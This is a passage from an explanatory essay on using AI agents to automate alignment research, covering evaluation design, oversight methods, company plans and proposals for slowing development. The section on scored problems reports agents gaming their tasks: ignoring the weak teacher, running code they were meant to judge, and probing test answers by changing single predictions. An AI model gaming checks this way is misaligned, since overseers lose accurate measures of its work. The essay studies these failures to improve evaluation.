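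Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from thinking of ideas and testing them to designing evaluations. This requires finding data, models and measures on which agents can make real progress without exploiting flaws in the score.

Leike thinks that researchers already have usable measures for much of the field, and he lists several such areas in *Alignment is not solved*. For example, the metric "performance gap recovered" measures progress on supervising stronger models, and automated audits measure how well a company's released models behave. In other areas, he suggests, researchers could write a marking scheme, let agents work towards it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. He also thinks alignment researchers will be able to follow the work of an automated researcher at about human level, because the work is in their own field.

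Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear criteria, although it spent much of the year on methods for supervising them. His best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the tasks for which the team had answers to compare. If agents have poor taste, he would let them try many things, keep the most interesting results and have those results replicated many times. Replication protects against lucky results, but much less against a false assumption that all the agents share.

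A reader made this objection in a comment on the essay, and added that people can't isolate the parts of research that need judgment. An agent writing ordinary experiment code makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike observed that taste takes up very little of his team's time, but he may be counting only the decisions that people notice making. If the reader is right, agents already make many of the judgments that Leike would keep for people, and nobody has time to check them all.

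Carlsmith takes a position between these views. He thinks the path to safe superintelligence will need conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. He compares this to building an AI system that can do physics, which doesn't require its developers to make discoveries in physics first. In the meantime, agents could run many experiments on how to check conceptual work. He accepts that someone would still have to combine the results into a judgment about whether the automated researcher is safe.

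The experiments in which agents beat human baselines support the first half of this case, that agents can make fast progress on alignment problems with a good measure of success. They provide much less evidence that this progress leads to trustworthy answers on problems that lack one. The one method that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model made no clear difference.

### Turning vague problems into scored ones

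If finding good ways to score more research problems raised the share of work that agents speed up from 60 to 80 per cent, the overall speed-up in the illustrative case would rise from 2.2 times to 3.6 times. This remedy has the most evidence behind it, but it also gives agents scores they could exploit.

Wen and colleagues tried hard to stop their agents from gaming their tasks, but the agents still found ways to do it. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the weak teacher whose labels it was supposed to learn from. In coding, agents ran the programs they were meant to judge. Agents also worked out the correct answers to some test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.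 Limiting how often an agent could submit its work helped only when the limit was strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

The team caught these tricks and disqualified the results. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding had worked even on test data chosen to differ from the training data, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets, which is good advice where such datasets exist. Using several benchmarks for each failure helped Chen and colleagues, but people had to check those benchmarks first.

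For a vaguer problem, choosing the measure may take most of the effort. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents will eventually design their own measures, and that a flaw in one would affect all the research that relies on it. Researchers can reasonably let agents propose measures now, as long as people check those measures against cases where the answer is already known.

### Keeping records of failed experiments

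Wen and colleagues propose training later agents on the logs of earlier ones, including their failures. This addresses the lack of precedent more directly than any other remedy, and it could keep agents from repeating experiments that earlier agents found useless. Training can also teach research habits that written advice does not, as it did for Faraday, the small model trained to replicate papers.

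The logs would help less with problems that lack a score. Agents can learn from a record of a thousand attempts if each has a reliable result, but on an unscored problem nobody knows which attempts to imitate. Later agents might learn to repeat earlier agents' mistakes. Training on the same logs would also make agents more alike, and Bowkis and colleagues list shared training data as one cause of correlated errors.

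Human records may also be worth collecting for testing agents. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project and comparing how well agents and people continue it. If researchers also ran the test without the notes, they could learn how much of the agents' difficulty comes from missing context.

### Learning from easier tasks

Developers could train agents on work that people can judge and hope the skills carry over to work that people can't. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check only the first two. Developers could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on the third.

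In alignment, an agent might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and then have to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the practice can be no better than the tests, however similar the two tasks look. If the tests don't measure honesty, an agent could become very good at predicting their results and learn little about honesty. They also argue that a model's skill at writing doesn't show that skills will carry over, because people can judge writing well enough to train a model on it directly.

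A theory of how models generalise would help developers predict which skills transfer. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, they would have to decide how far to trust that AI before they had the theory.

For now, the best test may be research that people completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, because the results are known but aren't in the model's training data. Someone could train a model on easier problems and see whether it reaches the right conclusions on this newer research. The test would cover only questions that people have settled, so it could not show how a model would do on unsettled ones.

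### Using AI to help people check

Another possibility is to improve the judges. People could divide a difficult question into smaller ones they can answer, or have two models argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether these methods work. Carlsmith suggests taking recent results in string theory that a model has not seen, and asking physicists from other specialities to reproduce them with the model's help. For philosophy, researchers could put subtle mistakes into arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. AI agents could run many of these experiments, which is one way that progress on easily checked work could help with work that is harder to check.

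No one knows how far these methods can go. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if someone divided it into small pieces and models debated each one. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the pieces will still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way to do this when the uncertainties are related, as in the example of the ten papers.

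One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from those studies alone, and the first would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. This would give reviewers much less work. But if the original papers share an error, a faithful summary will repeat it, so people would still have to test the papers' assumptions.

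### Keeping people on the conceptual work

Companies could also leave the conceptual questions to people. Weston and Foerster (2025), both then at Meta, propose a version of this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They argue that developers should aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, instead of AI that improves itself alone.

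The drawback is speed, since the 2.5-fold limit in the illustrative case would still apply. Carlsmith describes a way to lose less time, in which agents continue their research while people review it, and the reviewers step in only when they find a problem. This works if the reviewers find the problems, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt they will.

Human judgment is also an uncertain standard. In the TASTE study, experienced safety researchers often disagreed about which proposals were good, so the choice of reviewer could matter as much as the decision to have one. Human review is still useful because people make different errors than AI agents do. A person who disagrees with a group of similar agents may have noticed something they all missed, even if that person is wrong more often than the agents are.

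### What the companies plan

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and intends to use it on alignment as well as capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. Agents have the best results on well-defined tasks like the intern's, and the evidence is weakest for work that includes setting the questions. OpenAI writes that people still set its priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. It also accepts that progress on alignment may not keep up.

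Anthropic thinks large changes could come sooner. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of 19 October 2026, calls it plausible that by early 2027 the company's systems could fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include AI itself. This is a forecast, not a target, and Anthropic sets no date for automating alignment research in particular. In August it planned to study automated alignment training on models closer to the ones it releases.

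In the October update, Anthropic also retired the roadmap's alignment goal in its existing form while it considers which goals would be most effective. Part of that goal was to check a sample of training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, but the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble, which could make automated research easier to inspect.

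Google DeepMind described its general approach to safety in a 2025 paper by Shah and others, which Carlsmith cites as an example of conceptual alignment research. The paper predates the 2026 announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic and is a poor guide to what Google DeepMind now plans to automate and when.

### Buying time

If AI sped up capabilities research by 5.3 times and alignment research by 2.2, a company that wanted to keep the two in step would have to hold capabilities research to about 41 per cent of its possible pace. The leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic now want some kind of slowdown. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,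 Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely.

Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he has also proposed that companies agree on limits for their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but thinks this measure has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. For example, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what makes them useful as researchers. Anthropic plans to publish its own policy proposals on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it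 has not.

Restricting a model may slow research less than it seems to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent over the next week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

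Extra time helps most when the problem is slow progress. It protects against false confidence only if people use it to look for errors and test the shared assumptions behind their evidence. A company that already believes its model is safe has little reason to do this, though outside auditors might have more.

How much time people need is disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Carlsmith also considers extra time extremely valuable, but he doubts that governments and companies will manage a pause that long. This doubt is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate alignment research.
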